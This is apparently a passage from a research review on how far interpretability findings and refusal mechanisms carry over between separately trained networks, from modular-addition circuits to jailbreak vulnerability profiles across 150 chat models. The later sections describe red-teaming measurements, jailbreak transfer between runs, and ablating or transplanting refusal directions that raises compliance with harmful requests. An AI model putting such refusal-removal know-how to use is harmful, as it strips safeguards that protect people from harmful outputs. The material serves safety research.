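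Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on the task of completing "Mary and John went to the shop". Earlier work had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, and either could make activations less similar even if the algorithm were the same. Two of the Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

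A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts different kinds of token with how it labels parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 for all tokens together and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar. There is no obvious reason to expect the two tasks to use the same algorithm on ordinary text, so the 0.48 score shows that absolute congruity means little without a control like this.

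The theory gives bounds in both directions. Let $d_{\text{repr}}$ be the distance between the two networks' activations, and let $\epsilon$ collect the differences between their outputs and the errors from treating activations as linearly related to outputs. Under several assumptions about how activations reflect the underlying circuits,

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - \epsilon}{L + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\text{repr}} + \epsilon.$$

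$L$ limits how much a small change in a circuit can alter the activations, $\omega$ is the error in recovering the circuit's state from the activations, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the largest distances between any two implementations of each interpretation. A third result connects these quantities to the score and implies that variants of different interpretations will usually be closer to their own parents, unless the variants of one interpretation are very spread out or happen to resemble the other network.

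The lower bound means that a large enough difference in activations rules out near-equivalence. The upper bound is less helpful for the coarse explanations that safety researchers often want. An interpretation such as "the model refuses when $V$ is high" can be implemented in very many ways, so $\kappa$ is large, and even identical activations would not guarantee that two such interpretations are close.

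Measuring congruity also requires identifying a circuit first, because the variants are made by altering what lies outside it. If the identified circuit omits a backup head, some variants may no longer carry out the original algorithm. Comparing several seeds of one model would be a cleaner test than comparing GPT-2 with Pythia, because the seeds share an architecture and training data. A second, independent circuit search in each seed would check whether the score depends on which edges the first search found.

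## What separately trained networks share on simple tasks

Refusal is hard to compare across training runs because nobody can fully explain how even one model refuses. Researchers have therefore trained small networks many times on tasks such as arithmetic, where they can work out most of the mechanism and see whether it recurs.

Much of this work tests the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chris Olah and co-authors supported it in 2020 with evidence from image models, many of which had curve detectors in their early layers, computed by analogous circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong universality, the claim that the same features and circuits arise in every model trained in a similar way, from weak universality, the claim that models follow common principles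 but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and co-authors found that a small transformer did this by turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the Clock and reports that similar networks often use a different one, the Pizza.

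Both algorithms start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. With 12 numbers, $n$ sits at an angle of $30n$ degrees. To add 1 and 3, a network starts with the points at 30° and 90°, which are (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 1). The Clock multiplies their coordinates according to the usual formulas for the sum of two angles:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B, \qquad \sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B.$$

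The result is (−0.5, 0.87), the point at 120°, where the number 4 sits.

The Pizza averages the two points instead, which gives $(x, y) = (0.43, 0.75)$. This midpoint lies at 60°, half the angle of the answer, so the network still has to double the angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$:

$$|x| - |y| = -0.32, \qquad \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt 2} = 0.61.$$

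The point (−0.32, 0.61) lies at about 117°, and the nearest number is again 4.

The midpoint moves towards the centre of the circle as the two inputs move apart, which weakens the Pizza's signal. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

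For four sums whose correct answer is 4, the correct answer's scores are:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and the Pizza method cannot determine the answer from it. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments on addition modulo 59, a Pizza network answered 32.8% of sums correctly with only its main circle and 91.4% with three circles. A Clock network with three circles answered every sum correctly.

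The architecture strongly affected which algorithm a network learned. Attention can supply the multiplication that the Clock needs, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues mixed each transformer's learned attention with constant attention, which treats both inputs alike. Networks with mostly learned attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with mostly constant attention the Pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention before the Clock became the more common solution. In networks without attention, an extra linear layer made Pizza-like solutions more common.

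These settings affected which algorithm a network was likely to learn but did not determine it. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues also obtained a Pizza from a wide transformer with fully learned attention. Many other networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The rest used arrangements such as lines and more complicated curves, which the researchers did not work out in detail. Perfect accuracy on held-out sums was therefore weak evidence of which algorithm a network had learned.

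### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third (plus a few conditions). Another example is the 120 ways of rearranging five cards, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It has three steps:

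1. Turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ that multiply in the same way as the group elements combine.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when $c = ab$.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case.

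A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, called representations. The simplest one for five cards assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. It only narrows the answer to 60 candidates, so a network also needs a larger representation, such as one with 4 × 4 matrices.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found evidence of the algorithm in all of them. In the network they studied most closely, removing the part of the activations that corresponded to the product of the 4 × 4 matrices raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But the 50 networks they trained on the five-card group with different seeds varied in which representations they learned and how many. The networks appeared to share the algorithm but not the features used to carry it out, which supports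 weak but not strong universality.

Dashiell Stander and co-authors later challenged even the shared algorithm. They examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and concluded that the networks used circuits based on cosets instead. In modular addition, a coset is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number. For example, 1, 4, 7 and 10 all leave 1 when divided by 3. Two research groups had therefore explained the same kind of network with different algorithms, so their disagreement may not have come from differences between training runs.

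*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the competing accounts of modular addition describe the same algorithm at different levels of detail. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 4 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, apart from 1, so the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a set of numbers close together on its circle, which the paper calls an approximate coset. Neurons with different circles pick out different sets, and the correct answer is the number those sets share.

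This account makes a quantitative prediction. If a network uses $m$ circles chosen at random, the total score of the correct answer is $m$. With probability at least $\rho$, it beats every wrong answer by more than $\delta m$ provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus and $\rho$ is now a probability, not a matrix. For $n = 59$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, five circles are enough. A modulus a hundred times larger needs only nine. The number of circles in trained Clocks, Pizzas and ordinary MLPs did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

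This is good evidence that these networks agree at a more abstract level than Zhong and colleagues considered. But the Clock and the Pizza still differ in some respects. When Zhong and colleagues left a network with a single circle, the Pizza failed on inputs that were far apart and the Clock did not, so predicting the effect of that intervention requires knowing which of the two the network uses. McCracken and colleagues only conjecture that their finding extends to groups other than modular addition, though they consider the coset circuits found for rearrangements consistent with it.

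### Language models trained with different seeds

Language models are too complicated for this kind of complete analysis, so comparisons between them rely on partial descriptions. In 2024, Curt Tigges and co-authors followed circuits through the training of Pythia models of several sizes and concluded that circuit analyses are consistent across training and scale. The attention heads that performed a particular function could change during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. This was encouraging for researchers who study small models to understand larger ones, but the study covered only one model family and did not establish how much separate runs of the same model differ.

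In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model (14 million parameters) separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a model's two vectors for "lamb" predicted human ratings of how related the two meanings are. They also recorded how strongly each head attended from "lamb" to the word before it.

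All nine runs used the same architecture and training data, and they developed in much the same way. Performance changed sharply at similar points, and the largest changes in attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. However, the most attentive head was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, but its layer is not, because a head in layer 4 can use the output of layer 3 but not the other way round.

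The main Pythia-14M run provides evidence that such heads matter. Rivière and Trott disabled the attention of two heads in layer 3, separately and together, by setting their query and key weights to zero. This lowered the model's score more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did, by about a fifth of the intact model's score. One head mattered more early in training and the other later, so the heads responsible can change within a run as well as between runs.

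Rivière and Trott did not repeat the ablations in the other seeds, so those runs show only that similar attention develops. This attention may not be specific to ambiguous words either. In the original sentences, the informative word always comes immediately before the ambiguous one. When they changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", the strongest head in the main run mostly attended to "of". Trott's earlier study, described in the previous section, found the same split between layers 3 and 4 for heads that attend to the preceding token. The two studies may therefore have measured the same heads, in which case they support each other less than they seem to.

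Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four runs of a smaller transformer, with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. The runs differed in their initial weights and in the order of the training data. Instead of looking at what each head attends to, the researchers varied its weights slightly around their trained values $w^*$ and computed a quantity called susceptibility:

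$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[L(w) - L(w^*),\; \ell(w) - L(w)\big].$$

Here $L$ is the model's average loss and $\ell$ is its loss on one token. In the first term, only the weights of the head under study vary. A negative susceptibility suggests the head helps the model predict that token, and a positive one suggests it hinders the prediction. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and Wang and colleagues used them to map the tokens, placing those with similar values close together.

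The four maps looked much alike. The same types of token, such as numbers or the beginnings of words, appeared in similar places, and tokens that the induction circuit can predict separated from the rest in every run. The heads that formed this circuit differed:

| Run | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 |

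The first number is the layer and the second is the head. Head numbers are arbitrary, so it doesn't matter that they differ between runs. But runs 1 and 4 have two heads of each type while runs 2 and 3 have one of each, and renumbering the heads can't remove that difference.

Every final map had a region for spaces that follow other spaces, which suggests that the models keep track of how many spaces they have seen. In runs 1 and 2, but not in runs 3 and 4, a group of these tokens broke away from the rest of the map during training and later rejoined it.

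The similarity between the maps is weaker evidence of shared internal structure than it looks. In run 1, a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation in susceptibility, and it mostly separates tokens that nearly all heads support from tokens that nearly all heads oppose. Four models trained on the same text could easily share this pattern and still divide the work between their heads differently. The second direction accounts for under 3% but is more informative, because it distinguishes the heads of the induction circuit from the others in all four runs. Wang and colleagues also judged the overall resemblance from the maps and training curves, not from a numerical score of how well two runs match.

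### Models from different families

Networks differ more when their architecture and training data also differ. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B differ in training data and somewhat in design. OLMoE is similar to OLMo 1B in both, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks.

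The models performed four tasks: completing the "Mary and John" sentence, naming a year later than a given one, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. For each task, Xu selected groups of heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table shows the group whose removal reduced accuracy the most, with the change in percentage points.

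| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Previous-token heads, −82 | Heads attending to the repeated name, −32 | Heads attending to the correct name, −18 |
| Later year | Heads attending to the first year, −69 | No group above 1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next in sequence | Heads selected for attending to the latest item, −38 | Heads selected for attending to the latest item, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
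| Who lives where | Heads attending to the right city, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

On the first task, all three models scored the correct name higher than the other name at least 99.6% of the time, but each depended most on a different type of head. Removing the same previous-token heads from Pythia didn't affect its accuracy in the year task, so general damage from removing important heads doesn't fully explain its result on the first task.

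Some other entries are less reliable. Removing first-layer heads caused OLMo's 81-point loss on sequences, but removing random heads from that layer also caused an average loss of 58 points. On the last task, OLMo and OLMoE, the two models with the most in common, depend on the same type of head to a similar degree, although Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations do.

Xu's comparison with attention patterns is more useful for judging other studies. Pythia has heads that attend to the correct name, as a standard account of the task would predict, but removing them raised accuracy by 7 points. On the city task, removing the heads first selected for attending to the right city raised accuracy by 37 points. The table's −16 comes from a second selection that excluded heads mainly attending to the first token. Heads in two models can therefore have similar attention patterns but opposite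 effects on accuracy, so studies that compare seeds only by attention, such as Rivière and Trott's, may overstate how much the runs agree.

Xu had one checkpoint of each model, so could not tell whether these differences come from the model family or would also appear between two seeds of Pythia 1B. Tigges and co-authors' results within the Pythia family suggest that family matters, but testing this properly would require several seeds of each model.

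### Which networks have several equivalent circuits

A single network can also contain several circuits that do the same job, as in Méloux and colleagues' XOR experiments. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) tested when this happens by varying the design and training of small networks that learned logical operations. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, as they had for XOR. Training methods that encourage sparsity, so that the network relies on fewer weights or units, were only weakly associated with having a single circuit.

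Task complexity was also a strong predictor. As the tasks became simpler, the networks converged on one causal pathway but contained more redundant circuits for it. If the same holds for language models, the lists of edges should disagree most for simple behaviours in wide networks, even when the runs share a mechanism. Nobody has tested this in language models, and networks of a few neurons are a poor guide to the numbers to expect there.

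### From arithmetic to refusal

Adding modulo 59 involves only 3,481 possible sums, so a researcher can check them all. In the arithmetic results, networks that answer every sum correctly can still use different algorithms. Two chat models that refuse the same few hundred test requests may therefore also do so by different mechanisms.

It is unclear whether refusal should vary more or less between training runs than arithmetic does. Every sum has one correct answer, so training pushes all runs towards the same behaviour. Refusal has many borderline cases that the training examples don't settle, so runs can differ more. But the small networks learned their tasks from random weights, while a chat model learns to refuse after pretraining has given it concepts such as danger and illegality. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model start with the same versions of those concepts and may therefore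 diverge little.

Saying that two models share a mechanism "at some level" can hide important differences between them, as research on modular addition also shows. Researchers first described the networks trained on this task as Clocks, then as Clocks and Pizzas, and then as versions of one approximate theorem. Each broader description covered more networks but left out more of what distinguishes them. A description of refusal could likewise become general enough to fit two models that are vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

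## Refusal across pretraining runs

Two chat models can learn to refuse from the same examples and still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues measured how much of this difference comes from the pretraining data and how much from the individual pretraining run, then examined the models' internals for its cause. Earlier studies had compared refusal within one run, or between models of different sizes and families, but not between several pretraining runs using the same data recipe.

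### 150 models and their profiles

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection with three 1-billion-parameter models for each of 25 data recipes. The three runs of a recipe each used 100 billion tokens and differed only in their seed. Chang and colleagues post-trained each of the 75 base models with two seeds, which gave 150 chat models. They used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, including refusals, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

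Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times at temperature 1. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the fraction of its 20 answers that are not refusals, and its profile is the set of its vulnerabilities to all the prompts. The main statistic is the correlation between two models' profiles.

The sampling noise that Larsen measured would keep this correlation below 1 even for two identical models. Twenty responses reduce the noise but do not remove it, so Chang and colleagues correct for what remains:

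$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is the correlation between the profiles from its odd-numbered and even-numbered responses, adjusted upwards because each half contains only ten responses per prompt. In the recipe they studied most closely, two post-trainings of one base model had a raw correlation of 0.930. With reliabilities of about 0.945, the corrected value is 0.984. They also repeated twelve post-trainings with the same base model and seed, and the repeats had a corrected correlation of 0.9999 with the originals. The correction therefore seems to remove the noise without hiding real differences.

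### Which jailbreaks succeed

Chang and colleagues use "twins" to mean two models post-trained from the same base model. The table compares twins with models from different runs of one recipe and with models from different recipes. A template is a fixed wording that can contain many different requests.

| Measure | Twins | Different runs, one recipe | Different recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation of profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
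| The same, after removing how strong each template and how hard each request is | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
| A prompt that succeeds at least 90% of the time on one model also does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Success on the other model of the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| A template's lead of 10 to 20 points over another reverses on the other model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

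A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and a new recipe lowers it by another 0.032. The run mattered more than the recipe in all 25 recipes, and the drop for a new run was always between 0.145 and 0.209. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run.

Agreement in the first row looks fairly high even for unrelated runs because some templates work on almost every model and almost every model refuses some requests. The second row shows agreement after Chang and colleagues removed this common pattern, leaving each model's response to particular combinations of template and request. They used 1,212 prompts that combined 91 templates with 300 requests. The profiles of twins still agreed closely, but those of separate runs agreed much less.

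However, separate runs rarely give opposite results. Only about 0.2% of prompts succeed at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on a model from another run of the recipe. The prompts that succeed most often on one model are nearly as effective on the other. A jailbreak test on one checkpoint is therefore a good guide to which prompts are generally dangerous, but not to their exact ranking. The most successful template was the same on both models for 67% of twin pairs and 27% of pairs from different runs.

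The differences are still large enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues compared each of 75 models with a reference set containing one model from every run, and the most similar profile always came from the model's own run. With 50 random prompts instead of the full set, this held 98% of the time. When they left a model's run out of the reference set, they identified the recipe for only 24 of 50 models.

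### How often a model fails

The recipe matters more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on. It accounts for 49% of the variation in average vulnerability, compared with 32% for the base model within a recipe and 19% for the post-training seed. This ordering is uncertain. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, and with a second automatic judge, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the base model's rose to 49%.

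Someone who wants to know which of two recipes produces safer models might train one model on each. Chang and colleagues found that 23.4% of such comparisons put the recipes in the opposite order to their six-model averages. Even when those averages were at least 2 percentage points apart, 14.8% of comparisons went the wrong way. The standard error of a recipe's average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}},$$

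where $n_B$ is the number of base models and $n_P$ the number of post-trainings of each. The standard deviation between base models, $\sigma_B$, is 2.7 points, and the standard deviation between post-trainings, $\sigma_P$, is 2.1 points. A single model gives an error of 3.4 points, about as large as the typical difference between a recipe and the overall average. Post-training one base model four times reduces the error only to 2.9, because the first term stays the same. Three base models with one post-training each reduce it to 2.0.

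### Running the same seed again

The results so far could mean that the seed determines which jailbreaks succeed. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed. Both reruns had the original's starting weights and data order, so only hardware, software and rounding could make the three models differ.

Those small differences grew quickly. In short test runs from the same seed, almost every weight matrix differed slightly after one training step. By the end of a full run, the distance between a rerun's weights and the original's was about 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds.

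After post-training with this recipe, models from the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for twins. Sharing a seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between different-seed models and twins. On harmless prompts, same-seed models correlated less than different-seed models (0.819 versus 0.851). Two further runs each took their initial weights from one released model and their data order from another. Models that shared only their initial weights or only their data order correlated at 0.822, and models that shared neither correlated at 0.823.

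Recording the seed is therefore not enough to reproduce a model's weaknesses. Twins share one set of trained weights. A rerun from the same seed tests whether a mechanism is stable almost as well as a run from a new seed, at least with ordinary training software that does not force every calculation to repeat exactly.

### Errors by the judge and changes in the safety data

The WildGuard classifier labelled responses as refusals or compliance, and it often mislabelled refusals as compliance. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of responses from across the 150 models and judged that 29.7% complied, whereas WildGuard flagged 54.9% as compliant. The human labels confirmed only about half of the responses WildGuard flagged (precision 0.528), though it missed very little real compliance (recall 0.977). Correcting for precision lowers the models' average vulnerability from 0.528 to 0.278.

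Errors of this kind could inflate the similarity of twins, because twins often give nearly identical answers and the judge then repeats its mistakes. Chang and colleagues checked this by labelling 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. With human labels, the correlation was 0.635 for twins and 0.479 for separate runs, a difference of 0.156 before any correction for noise. With WildGuard's labels, the difference on the same responses was 0.203. The 95% interval for the difference with human labels is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect of the run is probably real, but the judge's labels may overstate it.

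The choice of safety examples can matter more than the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples in the fine-tuning data with the same number from other public sources. Twins still agreed more than separate runs, by 0.178. But when they compared versions of the same base model trained on the original and new safety examples, the correlation was only 0.558, while they had predicted more than 0.811.

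Nearly all of this drop came from WildJailbreak prompts. The original safety data included training examples from the same collection. The correlation was 0.390 on those prompts and 0.821 on the other group of jailbreak prompts, which is higher than the 0.773 between separate runs that shared the original safety data. The finding that the run matters more than the pretraining recipe therefore applies to models with the same post-training. If a developer changes both the base model and the safety examples, either change could have the larger effect, depending on the prompts.

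Nobody has made the same comparison with models above 1 billion parameters, and the results up to that size do not show a clear trend. Chang and colleagues counted non-refusals and found a difference between twins and separate runs of 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. When they counted harmful responses instead, the difference grew with size, from 0.064 to 0.114 and then 0.165.

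### Refusal directions from different runs

The experiments on model internals used three base models from one recipe, each post-trained four times. Chang and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' method to find a refusal direction in each of the twelve resulting models. In five, no candidate direction met all the usual selection criteria, so they dropped one criterion. Removing a model's own refusal direction raised its compliance with plainly worded harmful requests from 26% to 94% on average. Removing a random direction, which they tested in three of the models, changed compliance by at most 2.5 percentage points.

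At a fixed layer and token, the refusal directions of twins had an average cosine similarity of 0.947, while those from separate pretraining runs had an average of −0.021. Because each pretraining run has its own coordinates, Chang and colleagues used Procrustes alignment to rotate one run's direction into another run's coordinates. They fitted the rotation on 512 instructions that they had not used to find or test the directions.

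They then removed the borrowed direction from the second model, the target, and measured its relative effect:

$$T = \frac{c_{\text{borrowed}} - c_0}{c_{\text{own}} - c_0}.$$

Here $c_0$ is the target model's normal compliance rate, and the other two terms are its compliance rates after removing the borrowed direction and after removing its own. One model normally complied 23.4% of the time. Removing its own direction raised this to 95.4%, while removing the borrowed direction instead raised it to about 80%, so $T$ was 0.787.

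| Direction removed | Mean $T$ | Range over the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| From another post-training of the same base model, not rotated | 1.007 | 0.810 to 1.264 |
| From another run, not rotated | 0.003 | −0.018 to 0.025 |
| From another run, rotated | 0.903 | 0.427 to 1.200 |
| From another run, with a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts | 0.043 | −0.117 to 0.289 |

Chang and colleagues had decided that a borrowed direction worked if $T$ was at least 0.5 and at least 0.3 higher than with the mismatched rotation. The rotated directions met this standard in 11 of the 12 models. A monitor or edit built on one run would therefore fail on another run without a rotation, but rotating an edit would usually make it work.

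The effect of a borrowed direction did not depend on how closely it matched the target's own, so these results do not show that the two runs have the same refusal direction in different coordinates. In three models, the borrowed direction had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the closest of the target's candidate directions, yet $T$ was between 0.90 and 1.20. In three others, the cosine was above 0.9, but $T$ was only 0.59 to 0.79.

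The poorly aligned directions are surprising because removing one should leave most of the refusal signal in place. Suppose refusal depends only on the position along a direction $v$, and the activations differ only along $v$. Removing a direction $r$ whose cosine with $v$ is $c$ leaves $1 - c^2$ of that position, or 75% when $c = 0.5$. If the model still stops refusing, it may need more than 75% of the signal to refuse, or removing $r$ may also remove something else that refusal depends on.

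Compliance can also rise only so far. Removing a model's own direction already produces compliance of 80% to 98%, so a direction from another model that only partly matches it can reach the same ceiling. This could explain why poorly aligned directions worked so well, but not why some well-aligned ones worked less well. Wollschläger and colleagues also found several directions in a single model whose removal weakens refusal, so a direction from another model could work by matching one the researchers had not chosen.

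The rotation depended heavily on the fixed tokens that mark the start and end of each chat turn, which carry no information about the request. About half of the data used to fit it came from these tokens. In one base model, fitting the rotation without them reduced the cosine between the borrowed and original directions from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30. Including them may be reasonable, since the models' refusal directions come from the same tokens, but the match does not extend to how the models represent ordinary text.

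### Moving one number per prompt

Chang and colleagues studied why one run refuses a particular prompt and another complies, which removing a direction does not explain. They first compared each model's position along its own refusal direction for a pair of models, and checked whether the model with the higher position on a prompt also refused it more often.

The correlation between the two differences depended on where they measured the position. At the layer and token they had fixed in advance, the correlation averaged 0.306 over 72 pairs of models from the 24 other recipes. An exploratory search in the original twelve models pointed to a later location, the last token of the prompt at layer 13 of 16. They registered a prediction for this location before testing it on the 72 new pairs, where the correlation was 0.575.

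They also found that large internal differences between runs can be irrelevant to refusal. The runs differed most in their positions along the refusal direction at layers and tokens where those differences had almost no relation to which prompts succeeded.

The next experiment changed the position directly. For model $M$ and a given prompt, let $z_M$ be the position along $M$'s refusal direction, measured in standard deviations from $M$'s average over all prompts. Let $z_O$ be the corresponding value in a model $O$ from another run. Chang and colleagues added

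$$\sigma_M\,(z_O - z_M)\,v_M$$

to the input of layer 13, where $v_M$ is $M$'s refusal direction and $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation of its positions. If a prompt is at 1.1 in $O$ and 0.3 in $M$, and $\sigma_M$ is 60, the edit adds 48 along $M$'s direction. $M$ then places the prompt where $O$ would, relative to other prompts. They applied this edit at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the response. It needs no rotation, because only one number per prompt passes from $O$ to $M$.

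If that number accounts for the difference between the runs, the edited model $M'$ should have a profile as close to $O$'s as a twin's would be. The closure measures how far the edit moves it:

$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M', O) - r(M, O)}{r(M, M_{\text{twin}}) - r(M, O)}.$$

In the experiment, $M$ and $O$ typically correlate at 0.82 before the edit and 0.90 after it, while $M$ and its twin correlate at 0.984. The closure is the gain of 0.08 divided by the original gap of 0.164, or about 0.49. Across twelve pairings of models, closure averaged 0.492 and ranged from 0.395 to 0.622. About half of the difference between two runs therefore varies with a single coarse variable.

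Several controls support this result:

| Edit | Closure |
|---|---|
| $O$'s values on the correct prompts, first three pairings | 0.483 |
| $O$'s values assigned to the wrong prompts | −1.229 |
| Values from $O$'s twin instead of $O$ | 0.498 |
| The same edit at the layer and token fixed in advance | 0.029 |
| No change | −0.020 |

The result with the wrong prompts shows that the values must come from the right prompts. Average vulnerability changed by no more than 1.4 percentage points in any of the twelve pairings, so the edit did not simply raise or lower every model's refusal rate. Values from $O$'s twin worked equally well, which fits the earlier finding that twins share nearly everything that distinguishes one run from another.

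The closure would have been close to 1 if runs differed only in where they place each prompt along this direction. The other half may depend on other directions, or the two models may respond differently to the same position. Matching positions in standard deviations also assumes that the two scales correspond, which may not be exactly true.

Like any transplant at a late layer, the edit could carry over part of $O$'s answer instead of whatever produced it. Chang and colleagues tried to rule this out by converting the state at layer 13 directly into next-token scores and calculating how strongly those scores favoured a refusal. This early estimate of the answer correlated less with the differences between runs (0.349) than the position along the refusal direction did (0.575). Controlling for the estimate lowered the position's correlation only to 0.528. The position seems to contain more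 than an early copy of the answer, but this evidence is correlational, and there was no similar control for the edit itself. The experiment also does not show which heads or earlier layers produce the position in each run.

Chang and colleagues tried to test whether these differences are specific to refusal by comparing them with a direction for harmfulness, but the comparison failed because the harm direction mostly reflected how the instruction ended. They measured it at the instruction's last token, and in 71 of 75 runs the identity of that token explained at least 97% of the variation along the direction. This is probably because 84% of the harmful instructions used to find the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The same problem does not explain the refusal result, where the correlation went from 0.575 to 0.580 after they removed the effect of the last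 token. But without a working comparison, nobody knows whether another direction at layer 13 would have closed as much of the difference.

### When refusal forms during training

Refusal appears to form mostly during post-training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed it through one training run of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. He found a possible precursor of the refusal direction by comparing the base model's activations on the same two groups of requests. The precursor's cosine similarity with the final direction was 0.155, while the upper end of a range for comparable random directions was 0.070. The precursor stabilised over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, but its cosine similarity with the final refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

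Directions related to moral content developed differently. They had almost reached their final pretraining form by the end of that stage, and supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees (cosine 0.757). If fine-tuning shifts the network's coordinates by about that much, the shift is too small to explain the cosine of 0.155 for refusal.

Post-training can create refusal even though a model's weaknesses depend on its pretraining run, because post-training has to build on the concepts and coordinates that the base model already has. Two post-trainings of one base model share that starting point and reach almost the same refusal direction, whereas separate pretraining runs give post-training different starting points. This explanation is plausible but untested in detail. Chang and colleagues tried to predict what was distinctive about each run's profile from measurements of its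 base model, but the predictions fell short of the standard they had set.

Reblitz-Richardson also used interchange interventions to find out what refusal depends on in OLMo-3. Swapping a single harm direction across 42 matched pairs of requests changed refusal, and swapping more of the moral subspace had little additional effect. But the model's judgements of right and wrong kept changing as more of the subspace was swapped. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on broader moral content. The study tested one model from each family, so this difference could come from the particular training run rather than the family.

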